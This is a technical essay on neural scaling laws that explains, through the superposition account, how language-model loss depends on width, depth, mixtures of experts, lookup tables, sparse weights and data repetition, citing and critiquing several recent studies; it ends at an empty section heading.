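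According to this formula, raising the number of active features from 10 to 20 out of 10,000 multiplies the loss by 3.6, while a proportional rise would only double it. The network would have to be 3.6 times as wide to return to its earlier loss.

The two studies used different conditions. Guo and colleagues derived their formula by assuming many active features, but far fewer than there are dimensions. Liu and colleagues had at most 7.5 active features on average and as few as 10 dimensions. Their features also differed in frequency, and they used weight decay to control the row lengths. Because these conditions all differ at once, the results do not show which one determines whether the rise is linear or quadratic. Guo and colleagues did find a linear rise in networks too narrow to represent most features, where each dropped feature adds the same error however many others are active.

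Neither result changes the exponent of m. The average squared overlap depends on how many directions share the space, not on how many are in use at once. E therefore changes only the coefficient, multiplying the loss by the same factor at every width.

This assumes that E stays constant as the model grows. A wider model might represent finer distinctions and so activate more features on the same text. If E grew as m^0.05, then E² would grow as m^0.1 and the loss would fall only as 1/m^0.9. Even slow growth in E could explain a measured exponent slightly below 1.

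### Adding parameters without adding width

In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward block multiplies each token's m-dimensional vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to m dimensions. A mixture of experts replaces this block with many parallel ones, called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the token's vector.

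All the experts read from the same m-dimensional vector and write back to it. About 8m² of an ordinary layer's 12m² parameters are in the feed-forward block. Replacing this block with 64 experts of the same size therefore multiplies the parameter count by 43 without widening the vector. An ordinary model that grew 43-fold with a constant ratio of width to depth would become 3.5 times as wide, and its width term would fall to 29% of its former size.

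Two models from *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) show the difference. Both have 15 layers, a width of 1,664 and about a billion active parameters, the ones used for each token. The dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while the mixture of experts has 8.5 billion in total. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/1,664 in both.

On the superposition account, the extra experts should leave the width term unchanged. Liu and Gore expect a mixture of experts, like looped transformers, to change only the coefficients, especially the depth coefficient c_ℓ. With their Chinchilla coefficients, a model with 15 layers and a width of 1,664 loses 0.23 nats to limited width and 0.20 to limited depth. Experts that improved only the processing within layers could remove at most the 0.20 nats lost to depth. They fitted only dense models, so this is still a prediction.

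### Whether the advantage over dense models grows

If a developer makes the whole model larger while keeping the number of experts fixed, the fraction of compute saved over dense models could stay constant or grow. A constant fraction would suggest that sparsity lowers the scaling law's coefficient, while a growing fraction would suggest that it increases the exponent.

The first large study of how this saving changes with model size, by Clark and colleagues in 2022, concluded that it shrinks, and that mixtures of experts are more efficient only up to a certain size. They trained all their models on the same amount of data. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, varied the amount of data as well. They trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, in which each token used one expert per layer. Their formula has the Chinchilla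 form, but the exponents for model size and data can both change with the number of experts.

In their fit, experts help less as the model grows on a fixed amount of data, which matches the earlier result, but they help more as the amount of data grows. When model size and data increase together in the best proportion, the saving grows with compute. The table shows the best number of active parameters for two training budgets, which are measured in arithmetic operations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

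| Experts | Best active size, 10²⁰ operations | Best active size, 10²² operations | Growth with compute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 18.8 billion | C^0.52 |
| 8 | 0.99 billion | 14.4 billion | C^0.58 |
| 32 | 0.67 billion | 12.2 billion | C^0.63 |

In a formula of this kind, the best model size grows as a power of C, and that power is the data exponent divided by the sum of the data and size exponents. If both exponents were one-third, as Liu and Gore propose, every entry in the last column would be C^0.5. The fitted data exponent is about 1.1 times the size exponent for dense models and about 1.7 times for models with 32 experts.

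Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a shift in the other direction in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They measured model size by operations per token, and the best size grew as C^0.54 for dense models and C^0.51 for a mixture of experts. The two studies used different expert sizes and training recipes. Until someone reconciles their results, neither study is good evidence that experts change the size and data exponents in a particular way.

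Tian and colleagues agree that the saving grows with compute. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and varied the share of active experts from 100% down to 0.8%. The smallest share gave the lowest loss at every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Their fitted formula implies that with 3.1% of experts active, the saving grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. That corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.183, about a tenth larger than the one-sixth for dense models.

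The fits leave out the irreducible loss, but this probably did not cause the growth in the saving. At equal compute, a mixture of experts is closer to the irreducible loss than a dense model is, so leaving it out makes the mixture's curve look flatter than the dense model's and should make the saving appear to shrink.

The formula also puts a limit on the saving. For a budget of 10²² operations, it predicts a sevenfold saving with 3.1% of experts active, but only about a 14-fold saving with an unlimited number of experts. If experts cannot reduce the loss from limited width, the saving should have a limit like this, though routing problems could also cause one.

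Some benefits of experts do not grow with scale. Splitting experts into smaller ones helped up to a point, and the saving varied with expert size in nearly the same way at every budget. This suggests that splitting changes the scaling law's coefficient.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, also finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows.

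In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) study the largest models, which have 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. At every compute budget they examined, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to about 98%, the highest share their data covered. They report that this trend agrees with *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025).

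The fitted exponents are 0.105 for total parameters and 0.207 for data, both well below one-third. Only the data exponent is well determined. Several combinations of the other values fit almost equally well, so the true size exponent could be quite different from 0.105.

The same formula implies that the advantage would reverse at large enough scale, where a dense model would have lower loss. The formula contains a term that depends only on the share of inactive parameters, not on model size or data. With 95% of the parameters inactive, this term is 0.08 nats larger than for a dense model. The superposition account has no such term, because the overlap error of a mixture of experts should also vanish as the model gets wider. The size of the term is poorly determined, though, and the models tested are far from the scale where the reversal would happen.

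These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but very sparse models use hardware less efficiently. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that, on a cluster of four machines running for five days, the best moderately sparse model would have a loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical support for fixed exponents, recovering the dense exponents when size is measured by active parameters. Routing adds a penalty proportional to k ln(eM/k), where M is the number of experts, k is the number each token uses and e is about 2.718. With four active experts, going from 64 to 256 experts raises this penalty by only about a third. Adding experts therefore mainly changes the constants, though the penalty can affect which kind of model is better at a given size.

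### A test of the width term

Tian and colleagues checked their formula by training Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.855 billion per token, alongside a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta reached a slightly lower final loss with about one-seventh of the compute.

This result is hard to explain if experts reduce only the depth term. If the two models had the same ratio of width to depth, and their active parameters grew with width and depth in the same way, the dense model would be about 1.9 times as wide. In Liu and Gore's formula, width accounts for two-thirds of the size-dependent loss of a dense model with the best shape. Ling-mini-beta's width term would be 1.9 times as large, which is 1.3 times the dense model's entire size-dependent loss. Ling-mini-beta would therefore have the higher loss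 even if experts reduced its depth term to zero.

At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. Ling-mini-beta may be wider than its active parameter count suggests, since small experts leave more of the budget for width. Experts may also reduce the loss from limited training. If neither is true, the width term depends on something besides width, which would be evidence against superposition in the shared vector as the cause of that term.

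The published formulas are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure size in parameters or operations and have no separate terms for width and depth. A better test would fix the width, depth and training data and add experts until the loss stopped falling, then repeat this at several widths. If superposition sets the width term, the loss at which each run levels off should include a part that falls as 1/m, where m is the width.

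### Crowding inside the experts

A feed-forward block has its own hidden neurons, often about four for each dimension of the vector, and these can be crowded too. If a block with 4,000 neurons has to compute 50,000 features, there are 12.5 features for each neuron. If the features were divided evenly among 64 experts, each as large as that block, each expert would have about 780 features for its 4,000 neurons, and every feature could have about five neurons of its own.

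The gain would be smaller if the router could not divide the features as cleanly. A token about the taxation of dogs may need features stored in different experts, in which case the model must either activate all of those experts or store some features more than once. The experts' outputs also have to fit back into the vector shared between layers, so experts can reduce crowding among neurons without reducing it in that vector.

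This relief could lower the depth coefficient by making each layer's corrections more accurate, and could also make the neurons easier to interpret. To measure the effect, researchers could train dense models and mixtures of experts on artificial data with known features, then count how many features each neuron represents. They would need to match the number of active neurons and compare only the inputs that the router sends to each expert. Otherwise a neuron could appear selective just because its expert sees few kinds of input.

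### Larger lookup tables

Lookup tables are another way to add parameters without adding width. A larger vocabulary adds rows to the embedding matrix and the language-model head. Some models also have a table of n-gram embeddings, with rows for sequences of two or more tokens. Conditional memory adds lookup tables to later layers, where recent tokens determine which stored vectors the model retrieves. A table with a million rows of 1,000 numbers each holds a billion parameters, but looking up one row takes almost no arithmetic.

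Looking up a row causes no interference because the tokens give its exact address, so the model does not have to recover it from a crowded vector. But the model then adds the row to the same m-dimensional vector as everything else, where interference can still occur. The layers no longer have to store and reconstruct the information in the table. If this account is right, larger tables should mostly lower the depth coefficient.

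They might also lower the width coefficient. If one stored vector for "New York City" replaced several separate features, fewer features would be active at once. With 50,000 features in all, reducing the active ones from 20 to 18 would lower Guo and colleagues' predicted loss by about 18% at every width. The gain would disappear if the model still needed the separate features alongside the combined one.

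Doubling the vocabulary in the head from 50,000 tokens to 100,000 roughly doubles the interference in the cross-entropy loss if the row lengths stay the same, because twice as many wrong tokens receive small amounts of probability. The lowest possible average squared overlap in 1,000 dimensions rises only from 0.00098 to 0.00099. A head with rows of length 13 could cancel the increase in interference by lengthening them to about 13.8. A larger vocabulary also splits text into fewer tokens, so a fair comparison has to use the loss per byte of text.

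### Few non-zero weights

A network in which most weights are zero can be easier to interpret, because each neuron connects to only a few others and a researcher can trace a computation through a small circuit. For a given network shape, the zeros cannot lower the best possible training loss, because a dense network could set the same weights to zero. How any increase in loss changes with network size depends on whether the number of non-zero weights in each row of a weight matrix grows with the width.

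Suppose each feature's row has k non-zero entries in random positions, all of size 1/√k with random signs. Two rows share k²/m positions on average, and each shared position adds 1/k² to the expected squared overlap. The average squared overlap is therefore

(k²/m) × (1/k²) = 1/m

This is the same as for dense rows, but the overlap is less evenly spread across pairs. With k = 10 and m = 1,000, about 90% of pairs have no overlap, and most of the rest have an overlap of magnitude 0.1, about three times the typical value for dense rows.

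If k stays at 10 as the network widens, overlaps become rarer but not smaller. The bias has to stay large enough to block them, so it keeps distorting the active features. In a rough calculation with 50,000 features and one active at a time, widening from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions removes only about a third of the error, compared with three-quarters for dense rows. The disadvantage of sparse weights would then grow with size, and the width exponent would fall below 1.

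If k instead grows in proportion to m, the same share of weights is non-zero at every size. The rows of a sufficiently wide network then share many non-zero positions, so their overlaps behave like those of dense rows and the loss again falls as 1/m. This calculation covers only the storage of features in random rows. Training could find better positions for the non-zero weights, and sparse weights might limit the computations inside the layers more than they limit storage.

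## At what widths the power law begins and ends

According to the superposition account, loss falls in proportion to 1/m only over a limited range of widths m. A very narrow model gets lower loss by dropping some features than by representing them all, and a model with as many dimensions as features has no overlap left to remove. The lower limit of the range depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and the upper limit on the total number of features.

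### Where the law begins

Guo and colleagues found the power law's lower limit in compression networks with 10,000 equally frequent features, an average of 50 active per input. In the narrower networks, the rows of W split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and one with lengths of roughly 1, because the networks had dropped some features and kept others, although nothing in the data favoured any of them. In the wider networks, all the rows had nearly the same length. The critical width, m*, is the smallest width at which the two groups merge. Loss fell slowly as the networks widened up to m*, then roughly as 1/m.

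The critical width follows from comparing two costs. For strengths between 0 and 2, dropping a feature adds an error of

(4/3) × E/n

which does not depend on the width. If the network represents r of the n features, each of them has an error from interference of about

(2/3) × E²r/(n²m) × ln(n/E)

This error shrinks as the network gets wider. It grows with r because each extra feature can interfere with all the others. When r equals n, the error follows the formula for strong superposition from the discussion of sparsity. The two errors are then equal at a width of ½ E ln(n/E), or about 132 in this experiment.

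At that width, however, the network still does better to drop some features. The combined error of the represented features is r times the second expression, so it grows as r². Adding one more feature therefore raises the total by twice the average error per feature: half comes from the new feature's own error and half from its interference with the rest. Representing the last feature pays off only when twice the interference error is no more than the cost of dropping it, which gives

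m* = E ln(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, m* is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. The trained networks were consistent with a value near this, and Guo and colleagues treat networks of width 350 or more as representing every feature.

The same calculation gives the loss on both sides of m*. The table sets the loss at 1 for a network that drops everything.

| Width | Features represented | Loss | Loss removed by doubling the width |
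|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m* | 10% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.25 m* | 25% | 0.88 | 14% |
| 0.5 m* | 50% | 0.75 | 33% |
| m* | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 m* | 100% | 0.25 | 50% |

The gain from doubling the width rises gradually, with no jump in the loss at m*, until it reaches the 50% expected from an exponent of 1. Even below m*, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it is not in weak superposition. With these numbers, the simple formula predicts about 38 features per dimension at every width up to m*, but in the experiment this ratio varied with width and peaked near the transition. The formula assumes that ln(n/E) is very large, a limit that Guo and colleagues could not reach in training.

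The growth of m* with E is better established than the exact value of m*. In the general formula, m* also depends on how much the strengths of active features vary, and it would be zero if they were all equal. But in the experiments, m* rose as the strengths became more equal. A fuller numerical version of the theory reproduces this trend. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also provide support for the general form. They guarantee that a simple readout can identify the active features when there are no more than roughly m/ln n of them.

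Unequal frequencies raise m*, because rare features are the last to be represented as width increases. More variation in the number of active features across inputs also raises m*. The transition becomes less distinct as frequencies become more skewed. It was clear for frequency exponents up to about 1, but at 2 the row lengths varied smoothly from common features to rare ones, with no separate group of dropped features. Tokens have a frequency exponent of about 1, so language may be at the edge of the range where a critical width makes sense.

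### Narrow students of a language model

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) looked for a critical width in a language model. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Students often stop improving before they match the teacher, and Sarkar and Deka propose that a student that is too narrow must permanently drop some of the teacher's features.

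Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. To count its features they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. At layer 12, they counted 28,665 features, with 218 active on an average token. Their formula for the critical width comes from compressed sensing, but it is algebraically the same as E ln(n/E). It gives

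218 × ln(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065

The other two layers they examined gave 1,147 and 1,186.

They then trained five students with the same depth and vocabulary as the teacher. The gap in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are identical.

| Student width | Parameters | Features dropped, predicted | Final gap, nats per token |
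|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Narrower students ended further from the teacher, as predicted. But the student as wide as the teacher also ended 0.586 nats away, though it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. Sarkar and Deka treat this gap as a baseline that does not depend on width. They fit the five gaps with a constant plus a multiple of the predicted loss from dropped features, and this fit explains 99.3% of the variation.

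Short training probably accounts for much of the baseline. The students trained for 30,000 steps of 16,384 tokens, or about half a billion tokens. The teacher had seen nearly 600 times as much text. The widest student had only 1.2 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Training the narrowest student for another 10,000 steps reduced its gap by a further 2.8%, so even that student's gap was still shrinking slightly when training ended at 30,000 steps.

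The results do not locate a critical width either. All five students are narrower than 1,065, so there are no measurements above it. A smooth power law in the width, with an exponent of 0.47 and a constant of 0.13 nats, fits the five gaps slightly better than the dropped-feature formula, though it has one more adjustable number. The estimate of 1,065 also conflicts with the measurement behind it. It implies that a width of 1,024 is too small to hold these features, but the autoencoder found them all in a teacher of that width. Either the true critical width is lower or the feature count is too high.

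Sarkar and Deka also tested whether the students still represented six broad properties of a text, such as whether it was French, legal or about sports. A simple classifier could read all six from the narrowest student's internal vectors almost as well as from the teacher's, with an average change of 1.3 percentage points. They estimate that this student had lost 88% of the teacher's features, and conclude that it had lost thousands of fine distinctions but kept the broad ones. That is plausible, but the test would give the same result if the student had kept most of the features and stored them less accurately. Searching the students for individual features from the teacher's dictionary would show which explanation is right.

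Guo and colleagues say the distillation results are consistent with their transition. A clearer test would start from a much wider teacher, use students on both sides of the predicted width, and train them until they stopped improving.

Ordinary training gives only a hint of where the power law begins. Below m*, dropping features adds less loss than representing them all, so a narrow model should have a lower width term than the 1/m trend of wider models would predict. At half of m*, it would be 25% lower. Liu and Gore left the two smallest Pythia models out of their fit for width and depth because the limits of the architecture did not yet dominate those models' losses. The two models are also the shallowest in the family, so their departure from the formula is not evidence of dropped features.

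### Where the law ends

Liu and colleagues conclude that, if tokens are the features, the power law in width ends when the width reaches the vocabulary size, at which point the width term vanishes.

The curve should leave the 1/m line well before that point. When there are many features, the lowest average squared overlap that the Welch bound allows is about

(1/m) × (1 − m/n)

so at a tenth of the final width, overlap is already 10% below 1/m. Guo and colleagues' formula for the loss contains the same factor. The table applies it to a vocabulary of 50,000. It uses the width coefficient that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla models, 381, and their best ratio of width to depth, 64, which makes the number of parameters N ≈ 12m²ℓ equal to 12m³/64.

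| Width | Parameters | Width term from 1/m, nats | Width term with the bend, nats | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 billion | 0.381 | 0.373 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 23 billion | 0.076 | 0.069 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 188 billion | 0.038 | 0.030 | 20% |
| 25,000 | 2.9 trillion | 0.015 | 0.008 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 23 trillion | 0.008 | 0 | 100% |

The model in the last row would have about 780 layers. A developer could reach the same width with fewer parameters by using fewer layers, though the model would no longer have the best shape. With 100 layers, it would have 3 trillion parameters.

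In nats, the bend is the same size in every row. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

(c_m/m) × (1 − m/n) = c_m/m − c_m/n

The second term, about 0.008 nats here, does not depend on the width, so fitting a power law plus an unknown constant will absorb it into the constant and give an estimate of L0 that is 0.008 nats too low. The fit will look perfect until the width reaches n. Past that point it predicts a small further fall, but the real loss has already reached L0. So the end of the law would look like a slight flattening instead of a drop below the trend. Published estimates of L0 differ by more than 0.1 nats, so nobody could detect a change this small today.

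The formula is only approximate when there are nearly as many dimensions as features, because interference then no longer follows a bell curve. Unequal feature frequencies would also make the power law end gradually as width grows, because the most common features get their own dimensions first.

Existing models are still far from the vocabulary limit. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288, which was 24% of its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, or 13% of its vocabulary of 128,256. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues examined, has a width of 8,192, or 5% of its vocabulary of about 152,000. Larger vocabularies have moved the limit further away. At a width-to-depth ratio of 64, a model whose width equaled Llama's vocabulary size would have nearly 400 trillion parameters.

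There is good reason to doubt that the vocabulary sets the limit. Developers can choose to split the same text into 256 kinds of byte or 150,000 kinds of token, and the number of distinctions needed to predict the text should not depend much on that choice. The byte-level models of Sun and colleagues also kept improving at widths two to three times their vocabulary size, though the larger models had more training data.

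Part of the width term could still end at the vocabulary size. Once the width reaches that size, the language-model head can separate all tokens from one another. Any loss from overlap among more abstract features inside the layers would remain, so the loss would keep falling as the model widened, but with a smaller coefficient on the width term.

### How many features there are

Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary size is only a lower bound on the number of features. If so, the power law would continue to greater widths. Liu writes that we cannot yet estimate how many features a language model needs, but argues that the number must be much larger than current widths because the overlaps between token rows keep falling as models widen.

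If interference had become small compared with the real similarities between related tokens, such as "cats" and "dogs", the average overlap would have levelled off. Liu sees no sign of that. This suggests that interference between tokens still matters at current widths, but it doesn't show how many features there are besides tokens. An untrained head would show the same fall in overlap.

Dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, gives actual counts of features. Sarkar and Deka found between 28,665 and 31,006 features in each of three layers of Pythia-410M, fewer than the 50,304 rows in the model's vocabulary. But their dictionaries had 32,768 entries, 32 for each dimension of the model, so they could not have found more features than that. Between 87% and 95% of the entries were in use, which suggests that the counts depend more on the size of the dictionary than on the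 model. Guo and colleagues cite work by Anthropic researchers that extracted millions of feature directions from the layers of language models.

Even a much larger dictionary would not settle the number of features, because an autoencoder with more entries can split one feature into several narrower ones. For example, a single direction for legal text can become separate directions for contracts, statutes and court rulings. The count then rises although the model has not changed, and it is unclear which count to use in the theory. Narrow directions that are almost parallel also do not interfere with each other the way independent features do.

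A count of features also depends on how rare a feature can be and still be included. Sarkar and Deka included an entry only if it was active on more than one token in 100,000. A feature for a small town or an obscure chemical might appear once in ten million tokens, so they would not have counted it. There may be a great many such features, and a narrow model would drop them first.

The number of active features is uncertain too, because researchers choose how strongly to penalize active entries when they train an autoencoder. For layer 8 of Pythia-410M, Sarkar and Deka report 235 active features per token in their table of measurements, but about 7,400 in their description of the training. The critical width is 1,147 with the first figure and would be about 10,600 with the second.

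An autoencoder can also find only the features that a model represents, so it would miss those that a model below its critical width has dropped. Counting features in models of several widths, using dictionaries large enough not to limit the count, could help to reveal this. In Guo and colleagues' theory, the number of represented features grows with width up to m* and then stays constant. If the count kept growing in wider models, either those models would still be below m* or wider models would be representing finer distinctions. In the second case, there might be no fixed n, and the width at which the power law ends would increase as models grew.

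Uncertainty about the number of features affects the upper limit much more than the lower one. If Pythia-410M had a million features instead of 28,665, still with 218 active at once, the critical width would rise only from 1,065 to about 1,840, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of features. But the width at which overlap disappears would rise 35-fold. The number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so it would rise about 42,000-fold.

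| Number of features | Parameters where overlap is 10% below 1/m | Parameters where overlap disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 28,665 | 4.4 billion | 4.4 trillion |
| 50,000 | 23 billion | 23 trillion |
| 1 million | 188 trillion | 188 quadrillion |

With a million features or more, no foreseeable model would come near the end of the law.

Guo and colleagues' formula suggests that it would be difficult to infer the number of features in language from the loss, as they hope to do. In strong superposition, the loss summed over all features is proportional to E² ln(n/E)/m. With E = 20 active features, raising the total number of features n from 50,000 to a million increases the loss by only 38%, the same effect as raising E from 20 to about 24. A measured coefficient therefore gives some information about how many features are active at once but very little about how many exist.

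### If training removes the overlap

The inverse relation can also fail at any width if training pushes a model out of strong superposition. In the toy model, ordinary weight decay was enough to do this. A developer might also do it on purpose, since models with less overlap should be easier to interpret.

Because of the Welch bound, a penalty that forced the overlap much lower would have to make the model drop features. The loss would then depend on how often the dropped features appear. For a frequency exponent of 1, the value measured for tokens, the share of all appearances that belongs to features beyond the first m is roughly

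ln(n/m)/ln n

If there are 50,000 features, a network with 1,000 dimensions that stored only the 1,000 most common would have 36% of the loss of a network that stored none. For strong superposition with 10 active features, Guo and colleagues' formula gives about 4% when features are equally frequent, and skewed frequencies would lower that further.

Widening the network would also help less.

| Width | Loss, common features only | Loss, all features overlapping |
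|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.043 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.021 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| 8,000 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

In the middle column, each doubling of the width lowers the loss by the same amount, about 0.06, so the curve is not a power law. Both kinds of network reach zero loss at the same width, when there is one dimension for every feature. Below that width, the network without overlap has the higher loss, by a factor that grows from about 8 to about 30 over the widths in the table.

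With very strong weight decay, some of Liu and colleagues' toy networks represented fewer features than they had dimensions, and widening them did not increase that number. The extra dimensions stayed empty, so the loss would level off above its floor. Liu states that the power laws for width, depth and training time will not level off at a non-zero value at any finite scale. For width, this holds only if training lets the model use its new dimensions.

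## When the law holds but more scale stops paying

Existing models are far narrower than the widths at which the power law should end, so cost is likely to limit their growth first. A loss term that falls as 1/m keeps falling as the width m grows, but each doubling of the width removes half as much loss as the one before and takes four times the compute.

### A worked example

Liu and Gore fitted the Chinchilla models with these coefficients:

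L = 381/m + 2.98/ℓ + 1,084/D^(1/3) + 1.785

Under this fit, the best model for a training budget of 3.6 × 10²² operations has a width of 4,096 and 64 layers, or about 13 billion parameters, and is trained on 469 billion tokens. The table shows the terms of its loss in nats and how they change as the model grows.

| Change | Compute | Width term | Depth term | Training term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
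| None | 1× | 0.093 | 0.047 | 0.140 | 2.064 |
| Width ×2 | 4× | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.140 | 2.018 |
| Width ×4 | 16× | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.140 | 1.994 |
| Width ×8 | 64× | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.140 | 1.983 |
| Width ×2, depth ×2, data ×8 | 64× | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.070 | 1.925 |

The first doubling of the width lowers the loss by 0.047 nats, and the third lowers it by only 0.012. After the third doubling, limited training accounts for 71% of the loss above L0, limited depth for 24% and limited width for 6%. Even an infinitely wide model would still have the 0.186 nats of loss that come from limited depth and training.

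Spending the same 64-fold increase in compute on all three removes 0.140 nats, compared with 0.081 for width alone. But balanced growth has diminishing returns too. The next 64-fold increase would remove 0.070 nats, and the one after that would remove 0.035 and bring the budget to about 10²⁸ operations. L0 makes up 86% of the total loss at the start and 93% after the first balanced increase. The first balanced increase raises the typical probability of the correct token from 12.7% to 14.6%, and no amount of scaling could raise it above 16.8%.

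Data, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1 when compute is allocated optimally, so width accounts for a third of it. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. Because the model-size and data terms have the same exponent, the drop in one cancels the rise in the other when the two terms are equal, which is where the loss is lowest. At the best ratio of width to depth, two-thirds of the model-size term comes from width and one-third from depth.

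These shares do not depend on the coefficients. If a better optimiser halved the data coefficient, the best number of tokens per parameter would fall eightfold, and limited training would again cause half of the remaining loss.

Many developers deliberately depart from this allocation because a small model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes training with 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 36 in the example. At that ratio, by the same formula, width accounts for 53% of the reducible loss and limited training for only 21%. Widening the model would then remove more loss than further training could, but it would make every use of the model more expensive.

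### A claim that the revised paper dropped

In the first version of their superposition paper, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that "this kind of scaling is reaching its limits". They thought that widening models was inefficient, not that it was impossible. The revised version omits the quoted statement.

The theory could not have supported the claim that widening suddenly becomes inefficient at some width, because an exponent of 1 gives the same proportional gain at every width. Whether widening is worthwhile depends on the size of the other loss terms and the price of compute, and the first version did not separately estimate the loss from depth.

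The first version also suggested that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters were growing mainly in depth. Meta's Llama 3.1 models did not follow this pattern. From the 70-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion-parameter model, the width doubled from 8,192 to 16,384, while the number of layers rose from 80 to 126.

### Whether training needs new data

When compute is divided optimally between model size and training, limited training causes half of the reducible loss, so it matters whether further training needs new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year. Scaling model size and data equally at that rate of compute growth would need twice as much data every year.

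Liu argues that developers need more training steps rather than more data. In the one-third law, the loss depends on the training time τ, and the number of tokens matters only because developers usually show each text to the model once. Liu and Gore conclude that pre-training may be limited by the number of steps. They expect that reusing a data set could keep lowering the loss once the data set is good and varied enough to give accurate gradients.

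Liu and Gore also treat the data coefficient as dependent on training settings. With larger batches, a model uses more tokens for the same training time. The data coefficient is about twice as large for Pythia as for Chinchilla, so Pythia needs about eight times as many tokens to bring the training term down to the same value. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large, constant batch size is partly responsible.

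If only steps mattered, a repeated token would be worth as much as a new one. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tested this on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 87% and 102% of a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

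When Chai and Xiong trained larger models on a fixed set of a billion tokens, more steps eventually raised the loss because the models were overfitting, meaning that they fitted the details of their training text at the expense of predicting new text. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after about four. Repeating each part of the data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, also raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even with the same numbers of steps and unique tokens.

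Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, a technique that limits overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs times the number of parameters per unique token. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced this penalty by about 70%.

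Even so, extra epochs were not always the best use of compute. With 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 epochs had a loss 0.14 nats lower than a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10 epochs.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute and only 200 million tokens. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the model grew, but towards a floor of 3.43 nats. Combining the outputs of many separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.27. Training on more unique data also lowered the floors, so data still limited the loss even with unlimited compute.

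The loss above the floor of 3.43 fell roughly as 1/N, an exponent of 1 rather than the 1/3 that Liu and Gore predict. The fit uses only four model sizes, but it is a reason not to assume that the one-third law for model size still applies when data are scarce.

Two other results are more favourable to reuse. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves the claim in its title for linear regression and supports it with experiments on language models. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) report that loss on fixed data keeps falling with compute if weight decay is scaled up and several models are combined. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, they recommend, by extrapolation, about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule does. Extra compute can therefore replace some new data, but much of it goes into larger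 models rather than more training steps.

Suppose the developer in the worked example doubles width and depth but repeats the original 469 billion tokens eight times instead of collecting eight times as much text. Assuming 4.3 bytes per token, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of about 0.1 nats per token, which would cancel about 70% of the 0.140 nats gained. If strong weight decay cut the penalty by 70%, only about a fifth of the gain would be lost. Both estimates extrapolate to a model nearly 300 times larger than those the formula is based on.

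Repetition can work better after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a pre-trained model learns from long worked solutions, several passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set for the same number of updates. This result concerns teaching new behaviour to a model that already predicts text well, so it does not support the step-limited view of pre-training loss.

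### Why loss does not determine ability

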